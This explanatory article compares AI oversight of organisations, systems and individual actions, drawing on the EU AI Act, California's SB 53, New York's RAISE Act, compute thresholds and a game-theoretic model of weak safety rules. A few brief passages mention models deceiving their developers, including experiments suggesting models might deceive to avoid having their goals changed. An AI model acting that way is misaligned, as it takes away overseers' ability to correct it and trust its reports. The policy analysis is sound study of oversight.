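# Overseeing AI at the level of organisations, systems or individual actions

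## Three things oversight can be attached to

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, inspections, tests and checks people use to try to keep AI from doing harm, and to find out what went wrong when it does. It can be attached to organisations, systems or individual actions. Organisation-level oversight consists of rules and inspections for the company or public body that builds, holds or runs AI. System-level oversight consists of tests, limits and approvals for a particular AI model or the product built on it. Action-level oversight consists of limits or checks on a system's individual actions, such as sending a message or making a payment.

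Public debate rarely distinguishes between overseeing organisations, systems and individual actions. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the press calls them all "AI legislation", whether they deal with faked videos, biased decision-making or rogue AI. The distinction matters to anyone who has to design oversight or judge its adequacy, because oversight can be sound at one level and fail to stop harm at another.

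### A wrongly paid invoice

Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. This one reads suppliers' e-mails, compares each invoice with the order and pays through the company's bank. The furniture maker's own staff built it on a language model that another firm trained and rents out over the internet. One Friday, an invoice for €48,000 arrives in the name of the regular timber supplier, with the right order number but a new bank account. The agent pays it, and the furniture maker loses the money because the invoice didn't come from the supplier.

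People could have stepped in at each level, and at different times: before the agent went into use, while it was running, or after the loss.

| | Before use | While running | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | An auditor checks that the furniture maker has put a named person in charge of the agent | The finance director reviews the agent's errors every month | The board asks why nobody noticed, and changes who answers for payments |
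| System | Staff test the agent on forged invoices and let it pay only bank accounts already on file | The model's developer learns of a new trick for fooling its model and repairs the weakness | The furniture maker takes the agent out of service and tests it again |
| Action | Staff write a rule that payments to a new account must wait | The rule holds the €48,000 until someone has phoned the supplier | Staff trace the payment in the logs and ask the bank to recall it |

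Only the restriction to accounts on file (technically, a permission) and the hold would have stopped this payment directly. The other measures make a bad payment, or a repeat of one, less likely.

Curl and Rozenshtein compare preventing harm with responding to it afterwards. Prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, but it requires someone to predict the harm, and a rule based on a prediction may forbid too much. Responding afterwards lets people learn from what actually happened, but the victim bears the harm first and has to seek compensation through a process that may be slow and uncertain. Money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover, which is a reason to catch the transfer early.

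Oversight can come from the state, an outside auditor, the model's developer, the company that runs the agent, or the employee who asked it to clear the week's invoices. Each has different information. The employee knows whether the company ordered the timber listed on an invoice, while the developer may know nothing about the order but a good deal about how its model responds to false information in a document. A state agency can compel answers from both the developer and the company running the agent if it has the legal authority, expertise and budget. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that those closest to the use usually have the best information about it, but may lack the resources or incentive to act on it.

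### Models, systems and the firms behind them

The furniture maker's agent and the rented model inside it are different objects. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, then proposed their own. They define a model in today's AI as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of the calculations). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. By these definitions, the agent's access to the mailbox and its link to the bank are part of the system. The European Commission similarly reasons, in its published answers on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a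 system, since it usually has some form of interface. The Act has no separate category for agents, so its rules for systems and for models both apply to them.

Adding components to a model can change what the whole system can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Position* as an example of abilities that come from the system and that testing the model alone may miss.

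Legal definitions are less clear-cut than these. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI *system* in almost the same words. A drafter who copies a definition from one law into another can unknowingly change whether a rule applies to models or systems.

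Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the application built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, focused on the model when it banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues see a possible gap in this remedy, because it changed the service while the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

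The developer trains or modifies the model, and the deployer puts a system built on it to use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The EU AI Act defines these roles slightly differently. Its "provider" develops a model or a system and markets it, or puts the system into service, under its own name. Its "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A European furniture maker that built its agent for its own use would be both the system's provider and its deployer, and the firm that trained the model would be the model's provider. CMS, a law firm, notes in *General-purpose AI models* that duties may then apply at both levels.

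A kind of use also differs from a single act. Paying suppliers is a kind of use, and the €48,000 payment on Friday is an act. A use-based rule covers a kind of use whichever system performs it. For example, the EU AI Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education and law enforcement, and sets extra requirements for AI systems intended for certain uses within them. Those requirements now generally start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. They govern how a firm builds and runs a hiring system, but checking each rejection letter is left to whoever reviews individual decisions.

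The line is not always clear. HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025, covered AI "decisions" affecting access to jobs, credit and other services. Its definition of a decision included anything that might materially affect that access. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a business might have needed to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

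### Triggers and duties

A rule has a trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, and a duty, what it then requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan insist on separating the two, and SB 53 shows why. Its basic trigger is a fact about a model. The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The tier with heavier duties adds a fact about the company, because a "large" frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

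The duties cover much more than the trigger does. Some apply to a particular model. When a frontier developer releases a new one, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Others apply to the whole firm, whether or not a customer ever uses the model. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased models from theft, uses internal governance to make sure staff carry out the framework, and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that in-house risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

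Ball and Ramakrishnan call the general design, a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, a possible intermediate step. They would prefer a trigger based on the company itself, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. A use can also trigger duties that fall partly on the organisation. The European Commission says that the EU AI Act prescribes no particular internal governance for companies in general, but a firm that provides a system for one of the high-risk uses must run a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff.

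SB 53 does nothing for the furniture maker. The incidents that developers must report under it involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The model's developer could comply fully with the law while the money left the account. This is hardly a defect, because legislators wrote the law for far larger harms, but it shows why a rule should not be judged by its trigger alone: it may apply to the right company and still require something that has no bearing on the harm in question.

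### Banks and medicines

Regulators in older fields have had to choose whether to oversee the firm or the product, and they have made different choices. American drug regulation is the standard example of overseeing the product. The Food and Drug Administration's *Development & Approval Process* explains that a company must test a new drug, generally in two well-designed clinical trials, and send the agency the results before it can sell the drug. The agency's physicians, statisticians and chemists review this evidence, usually without testing the drug themselves, and approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks for the people meant to take it.

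American bank supervisors assess the firm. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes programmes scaled to a bank's size and complexity, including one for US firms with less than $10 billion in assets. According to its *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, an examination evaluates whether the firm's practices are safe and sound, including whether it has enough capital and ready money. Large banks have additional duties, including stress tests and "living wills", which are plans for closing a failing bank safely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, these rules are meant to limit the danger that a large bank poses to the financial system.

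Ball and Ramakrishnan say the difference arises because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually won't become riskier because of something its maker does later. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year. They see advanced AI as more like banking because its products change quickly, attackers keep finding new ways to trick them, and a weakness in one of a developer's systems can spread to the others.

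The comparison suits the furniture maker's rented model rather well, since the developer can change it at any time and any lapse in the developer's security reaches every customer. It suits an open-weight model less well, because anyone can download and run the parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An open-weight model resembles the pill in that respect, although users can retrain the model. Product regulation can also continue after the sale. The FDA requires further trials of drugs that received early approval on provisional evidence, and may withdraw approval if the trials fail to confirm the benefit.

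Financial regulators have a more general test for choosing what to oversee, based on where the failure begins. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, favours rules on an activity when it can fail even though the firms performing it are sound, and rules on the firm when its failure would bring the activity down. Even in banking, some rules apply to the activity whatever kind of firm provides the service, and a 2021 paper summarised by Conventus Law (2021) includes the rules against money laundering among them. An "activity" here is a line of business, not a single transaction, but the same test can be applied to individual actions. The false invoice can get through even if the furniture maker and the model's developer are both well run, which suggests overseeing the payment process. The case for overseeing the developer is stronger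 when thieves copy an unreleased model, because they have exploited a failure of the firm.

### Where to put the weight

Few people in this debate want only one kind of oversight, but they disagree about which should be the main one. Ball and Ramakrishnan tentatively favour focusing on the largest developers, with some role for rules on models and uses. Supporters of rules on models want developers to bear the burden so that everyone else can use the technology freely, while supporters of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment and the law to apply when someone uses AI in lending or hiring. Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue for a combination, because AI's capabilities increasingly come from outside the model, and because rules on firms are hard to apply to open-weight models and can become box-ticking. They also note the objection that a patchwork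 of rules built too early would spread scarce expertise too thinly. People disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with new dangers from the most advanced systems, such as deception that arises during training, which a lender or an employer could hardly detect. The Texas bill dealt with unfair treatment in hiring, lending and similar services, where much depends on how the deployer uses the system.

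## Finding the level at which a given harm can be stopped

Because the best level depends on the harm, a designer does better to start with a specific harm than with a preferred kind of rule. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly advise lawmakers that an intervention is more likely to work the more precisely they identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They list seven kinds of actor on the path from the chip factory to the harm, including cloud providers, model developers and end users. A shorter chain is enough for most purposes: who builds the system, what it can do, who gets it, what it can reach, and the act that completes the harm. The table shows this chain for four harms.

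| | Stolen method | Dangerous ability | Wrongful payment | Biased hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | A developer's researchers find a better way to train models | A developer trains a new model | A furniture maker's staff build an agent on a rented model | A software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants |
| What the system can do | There is no system yet, only know-how | Break into computer networks | Read invoices and order payments | Score thousands of applications |
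| Who gets it | A foreign government | At first, only the developer's staff | The purchasing department | Employers |
| What it can reach | The thief's own chips | The developer's internal network | The company's bank account | The list of people invited to interview |
| Act that completes the harm | The thief trains a powerful model | Someone uses the model for an attack, or it attacks unprompted | A transfer to a fraudster | No single act, only a pattern of rejections |

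At each link, the designer asks who has the information to see the problem and who has the power to stop it, since these may be different people. Intervening is most useful before the harm becomes irreversible. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure leaves little time to respond, while a biased loan system does its damage slowly. The designer then counts the points someone would have to watch and estimates how much would be lost by stopping something harmless.

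Restrictions early in the chain tend to block more legitimate uses. Restrictions on advanced chips hold back medical research and climate modelling along with weapons development, because the seller of a chip cannot know what it will be used for. A restriction close to the harmful act can be much narrower, but someone has to be able to monitor individual uses.

Sometimes more than one actor could have prevented a harm. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, has a principle that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this principle to a system that produces false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They expect reasonable people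 to disagree about which of these was cheapest.

### A stolen method

Suppose an employee copies a developer's notes on its new training method and passes them to a foreign government. Rules on models and rules on uses would not cover this, because no model was stolen and no customer misused one. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models, but this requirement does not extend to training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for rules on the firm by citing this kind of theft, sabotage by insiders, and a developer secretly abolishing one of its own internal safeguards. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but they would struggle to describe one in advance, and the description might reveal the secret.

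The developer can prevent this copying because its security staff can see who opens which files and its managers decide who may open them. They have to act before the files are copied, since nobody can take back the knowledge afterwards. A mistaken block only keeps a researcher from the files for some hours, but a firm that locks everything down will slow its own work.

After the theft, the remaining links lie in a country where the victim's courts have no power. Curl and Rozenshtein think controls on computing hardware become more valuable in such cases, because a few companies dominate the supply: Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, and TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips. But if the stolen method makes training cheaper, the thief needs fewer chips, and the controls become less effective. The developer remains the best place to prevent the theft. However, regulators can't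 easily observe a company's internal practices, so enforcement depends on audits, investigations and whistleblowers.

### An ability that appears during training

A model can acquire a dangerous ability that its developer did not plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any dangerous properties to arise mainly during training, which is also when they are hardest to measure. Customers can rarely detect these properties, and they are the victims if the system defrauds its users.

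Only the developer is likely to notice a model's dangerous properties early, and only if it looks for them. A law that applies only to models that have shown such properties therefore gives developers a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers might instead have to report regularly whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or deploying, and what tests they ran. Oversight of the system and oversight of the organisation depend on each other here, because a test of the system finds the dangerous property, and a duty on the organisation makes sure that somebody runs the test and reports the result. The developer can then halt the training, though this leaves chips idle and causes a delay.

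Stopping the harm at the next link, by controlling who gets the system, can be much more disruptive. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks, China's Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and it then made the weights (the trained parameters) public. Restricting one developer's customers does not limit access to a model that another developer gives away.

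A model may also gain the ability later, when someone other than its original developer modifies it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine the firms and individuals who make such changes. Their changes can make the model more capable or weaken its safety features, intentionally or not. The original developer cannot foresee every change, and those modifying the model may know too little about it to judge the result. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will have to make the original developer reduce these risks, for example by limiting which modifications it allows. They would add duties for downstream developers where these developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

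### A wrongful payment

The answers are almost the opposite for the forged timber invoice. Only the real supplier knows whether it has changed banks, and the furniture maker can phone to ask. The model's developer could make the model better at spotting forgeries, but it can't know whether this supplier has changed banks. Both the furniture maker and its bank can hold the transfer. Curl and Rozenshtein describe platforms that turn digital outputs into real events as the last major chokepoint before harm, and here the bank is such a platform.

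Suppose the agent pays 400 invoices a month, six of them to accounts it has not paid before. If a person had to approve all 400, there would be little point in having the agent. Checking the six by phone takes perhaps an hour, and a supplier that really has changed banks waits a day for its money. Both are minor compared with a €48,000 loss.

The check takes little effort because one simple fact, whether the account number is new, identifies most of the risk. Where no such fact exists, checking actions means either reviewing nearly all of them or guessing which ones to review, so the designer has to step in earlier in the chain and limit what the agent can reach.

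### Discrimination across thousands of decisions

Suppose a ranking tool invites 30% of male applicants and 26% of equally qualified female applicants to interview. With 50 applicants of each sex, it would invite 15 men and 13 women, a gap nobody would notice. With 5,000 of each, it would invite 1,500 men and 1,300 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times. Someone who reviewed the rejection letters one by one could still find them all reasonable.

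The harm is visible only across many applicants. Each applicant sees one letter, and a small employer may see too few applicants in a year to notice a gap. The firm that sells the tool could find it by pooling results from all its customers, if they share their data. An employer can stop using the tool, but the firm can also change it. The harm builds up slowly enough to allow correction, though correcting the tool does not give the job to people already turned away. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that lawsuits serve such groups poorly, because each person's loss may be too small to justify suing even when the total is large.

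They see an advantage in regulating deployers here, because an agency can set a limit on bias in hiring and use real-world data to check whether employers meet it. The agency must still decide what to measure, and researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot hold at the same time. A mistaken ban can also do harm, since employers may go back to human recruiters with biases of their own. Oversight should therefore focus on the tool as employers use it, as use-based laws do, and someone should have a duty to keep and combine the records.

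### How many points someone has to watch

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms in the United States that develop the most advanced AI. Developers ranging from individuals to large corporations build a far larger number of systems on those firms' models. Actions outnumber systems many times over. If 1,000 companies each ran a purchasing agent like the furniture maker's, those agents alone would make 4.8 million payments a year.

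A regulator can get to know ten firms well. Curl and Rozenshtein add that companies in a concentrated industry have more capacity to comply and have reputations to protect. They also cite evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment, which favours oversight at points where inspectors can check what is happening.

The number of points to check can mislead, though, because it matters more whether each one needs human judgement. Ten firms contain thousands of employees and machines, and an inspector will see only a sample of what they do, while software can compare all 4.8 million payments with a list of known accounts with very little effort. The figure of five to ten firms also leaves out foreign developers such as Moonshot, and it relies on the worst dangers staying at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if highly dangerous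 abilities spread to many smaller developers, rules on the largest firms would still be necessary but might no longer be adequate, and they have no very good answer for the rest.

### When the danger lies in a combination

A chain follows one harm at a time, and the theory of financial regulation gives a reason to doubt that this is always enough. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, a paper by Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements, classifies rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule constrains one activity, whatever else the firm does, as operational standards for payment services can. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities inside a firm, as minimum capital for banks does by relating a bank's funding to the riskiness of its lending. On this definition, a limit on mortgages is activity-based even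 if it applies only to banks, so the terms do not correspond exactly to oversight of actions and of organisations.

They add a second condition to the test of where the failure begins: limits on an activity suffice only if a regulator can constrain it effectively without considering the firm's other business. Much of banking does not meet this condition. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow and makes mortgages that borrowers repay over 25 years. Even if it does both competently, combining them is dangerous because the bank cannot call in its mortgages if all its depositors want their money this week. A limit on deposits alone or on mortgages alone would not address this danger, which is why rules on whole banks are at the core of financial regulation. Regulators can also combine limits on activities with rules on whole banks, for instance by capping a mortgage at a share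 of the house's value and setting a capital requirement for the bank.

The forged invoice does meet this second condition. Nothing else in the furniture maker's business changes whether the new account is genuine, so a limit on payments can work by itself. An AI developer's situation can be more like the bank's. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous, non-public biological data, and a much weaker model with some of that knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, but together they could pose a serious risk. A designer who drew a separate chain for each model would miss that risk.

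The procedure therefore needs another step after the chains are drawn, in which the designer compares them and looks for links they share, such as a security team that protects every model or one model that monitors all the others. If a single failure in a shared link would disable several safeguards, someone has to oversee the firm as a whole. The comparison with banking is limited, because a supervisor can calculate a bank's capital ratio but has no agreed measure of the danger two models pose in combination.

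Both kinds of rule also leave gaps when business moves, as a diagram from the IMF (2014) illustrates. Rules on one type of firm don't cover an activity that moves to another type. For example, a law confined to the largest AI developers would not cover a dangerous service that moved to a small one. Rules on one activity don't cover firms that switch to a different activity, so a law confined to AI in hiring would not cover a ranking tool that a staffing agency began using to assign shifts.

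Between 2016 and 2018 an American council of regulators released GE Capital, AIG and Prudential from the special supervision it had imposed on them as systemically important firms, and international bodies moved towards activity-based rules for insurers. *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) criticises the American decisions. *Fintech regulation* (2021), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that there is a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules, including for large technology companies that have moved into finance. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev would start with activity-based rules for those companies but consider such rules generally insufficient, because the failure of one company could disrupt many services at once.

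### When one firm's duty changes another firm's effort

So far, each actor in the chain has behaved the same way whatever rules applied to the others. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, drop that assumption. They built a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of parties whose best choices depend on what the others do, and later published the work in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It has two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. In the simplest version, each firm chooses only how much to invest in safety, which is a single number. The moves come in this order:

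1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue. The generalist will get a share δ and the specialist the rest.
3. The generalist brings safety up to a level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, so a safer product earns more.

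Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. Because a firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, each further step costs more than the one before, and two firms sharing the work spend less in total than one firm doing it all.

The results are easiest to follow with c₀, c₁ and r all equal to 1 and the revenue split equally. The table shows what the firms then do under four different rules.

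| Minimum safety | Level the generalist reaches | Final level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the generalist has a reason to invest, because if it did nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25 and the generalist would earn only 0.125. A rule that makes the specialist reach at least 0.49, whatever the generalist does, removes that reason, so the generalist invests nothing. The specialist barely breaks even but stays in the market, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

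A weaker minimum can reduce safety even more. At 0.38, the generalist still prefers to do nothing, and final safety falls by about a quarter. The generalist returns to its original investment only when the minimum is below 0.375. Laufer and colleagues call this fall in safety backfiring, and it happens only when the minimum is lower than the safety the firms would have reached without it.

The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. For the simple game, Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum on the specialist will backfire. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the generalist's share is larger. In a revised version of the paper, they let the firms invest in performance as well, and find the same effect in every game of this type where both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.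 Rules on the generalist alone do not backfire in the model.

The last row of the table is more hopeful, because suitable minimums for both firms double safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms could not achieve this through promises alone. Once the generalist had raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, which would raise its own profit to 0.313 and cut the generalist's to 0.125. The generalist can foresee this, so it never makes the investment unless a legal duty on both firms makes those promises credible.

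These results depend on the strong assumptions that the regulator can measure safety and penalise any shortfall, and that customers pay more for a safer product. If the market rewarded performance alone, the firms would invest nothing in safety without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment. The proofs cover only one specialist and leave out competition. They also assume that the specialist can add to the generalist's safety but never reduce it, whereas Williams and colleagues are concerned with modifications that reduce it. Because the model treats safety as one number, the specialist can always make up for the generalist's neglect by spending enough. If a dangerous ability arose in training, the specialist may be unable to do so however much it spends, and the generalist's withdrawal would then do more harm than the model implies. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East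 that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

Laufer also argues there that asking which single actor is best placed to prevent a harm misses the point, which puts him at odds with Curl and Rozenshtein's advice. In the invoice fraud case, suppose a law made only the companies that run purchasing agents responsible for catching bad invoices. The furniture maker would hold payments to new accounts, which would stop the forger, but the model's developer might then put less work into training its model not to take documents at face value. A genuine supplier that padded its bills would pass the hold because its account is already on file, and the agent would be less likely to detect the padding. After choosing a link, the designer should therefore ask what everyone else in the chain will stop doing, and keep a duty on those whose work nobody further along can replace.

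## Deciding which developers and models a rule covers

The duties that nobody further along the chain can take over belong mostly with the model's developer. A law that imposes them still has to distinguish a company training one of the world's most capable models from a student training a small one on a laptop. Lawmakers have mainly drawn that line using training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and the developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use the developer's spending on AI research.

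| Rule | Line for the model | Line for the firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 operations, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
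| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties, more than $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties, more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | More than $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development | Proposal |

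### What the legal texts count

Only one of the two European figures, 10^25, is in the AI Act itself. Under *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. For example, a chess program that took 10^24 operations to train is not a general-purpose model, because it can only play chess.

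The American laws have shorter rules for counting operations. *California SB 53* (2025) counts those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Its revenue test covers all sales by the developer and its affiliates, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would immediately count as a large frontier developer.

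The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats these definitions almost word for word. It also exempts universities in the state insofar as they do academic research on AI, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers, so the law does not cover the furniture maker with the purchasing agent. That summary puts the revenue threshold at $500 million "or greater", but the legal text requires revenue "in excess of" that amount. Illinois has adopted the same two numbers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

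The RAISE Act's test for large developers changed after the governor first signed it, so older summaries may be out of date. JD Supra describes the earlier version, in which a large developer had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models. That version also covered some distilled models, meaning smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the spending test would have reached more companies, since most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue.

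SB 53 became narrower in the legislature too. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill's sponsors responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions.

### The argument against counting operations

SB 1047, a California bill, would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. Its threshold of 10^26 training operations was a rough stand-in for the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research had shown that models become dangerous at that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to stand-ins in general, which are common in law, but they argue that this one stopped tracking what models can do.

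In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less computation to train.

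This objection is stronger for some kinds of computation than for others. SB 53 and the European guidelines both count reinforcement learning, so computation that a developer shifts there from early training still counts towards the total. Neither counts the computation a model uses to answer customers, so a developer can increase that tenfold without changing the total that determines whether the law applies.

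Even the computation that counts is hard to add up. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a law would have to settle, such as whether to include computation used to generate artificial training data or to try a technique that did not improve the model. Eleven days after they published their paper, the European Commission answered several of these questions.

| Computation spent on | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25 line? |
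|---|---|
| Generating private artificial training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating artificial data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training the larger model from which this one is distilled | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests | No |

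Each answer is defensible, but together they let developers leave some computation out of the total. A developer can use most of its computation to train a large model, distil that into a small one and sell only the small one, whose total excludes the large model's training. The list also omits training runs that crash and restart from an earlier point, and a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, in which a developer uses a powerful model to discover a better design and then trains a new model with that design using far less computation.

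Providers also only have to estimate their total to within 30%, so one that honestly reports 8×10^24 operations might have used 1.04×10^25, which is over the threshold. SB 53 covers how to count operations in one sentence, so the same model could exceed a given threshold under one law's method of counting and not under another's. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit such differences and regulators to respond by auditing training records, which would take up inspectors' time without making anyone safer.

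The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold covers more models as computing becomes cheaper. Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026 that a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Regulators with few technical staff would have to divide their attention among all of them, though most would no longer be among the most advanced.

### Abilities and new models as triggers

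Lawmakers could cover any model with a dangerous ability instead of using stand-ins. Developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, as the case of the ability that appears during training showed. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Experiments had suggested that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disputed whether this predicted behaviour outside the laboratory. A model's abilities may not even be definite while it is still in training. A main reason to regulate the most advanced developers early is to find out which abilities are dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to make coverage depend on already knowing.

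The EU's presumption partly avoids the incentive not to test. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations is covered whether or not it tests the model, and it needs evidence to rebut the presumption. A provider that expects reassuring results therefore has a reason to test. The presumption gives no such reason to a provider just below the threshold, because a worrying result could lead the Commission to designate its model.

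Regulators must also decide what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and build software around them. Requiring a safety report after every small change would be unworkable, but a more general test might miss an important change. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep assessing the model's risks throughout. California requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, but lets large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

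The regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would avoid the definition altogether. Developers would also have to report any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whatever they called it. This is a good answer, but it concerns what a law should require more than which firms it should cover. A law could require regular reports from any firm that had once trained a model above 10^26 operations, and SB 53 already requires periodic summaries of in-house risks from the larger ones. Similarly, the risk that someone steals a training method calls for duties that cover the whole firm, but it matters little which fact brought the firm under the law. Only the problems of counting and of outdated thresholds are direct arguments against using compute as a trigger.

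### Using the firm's spending instead

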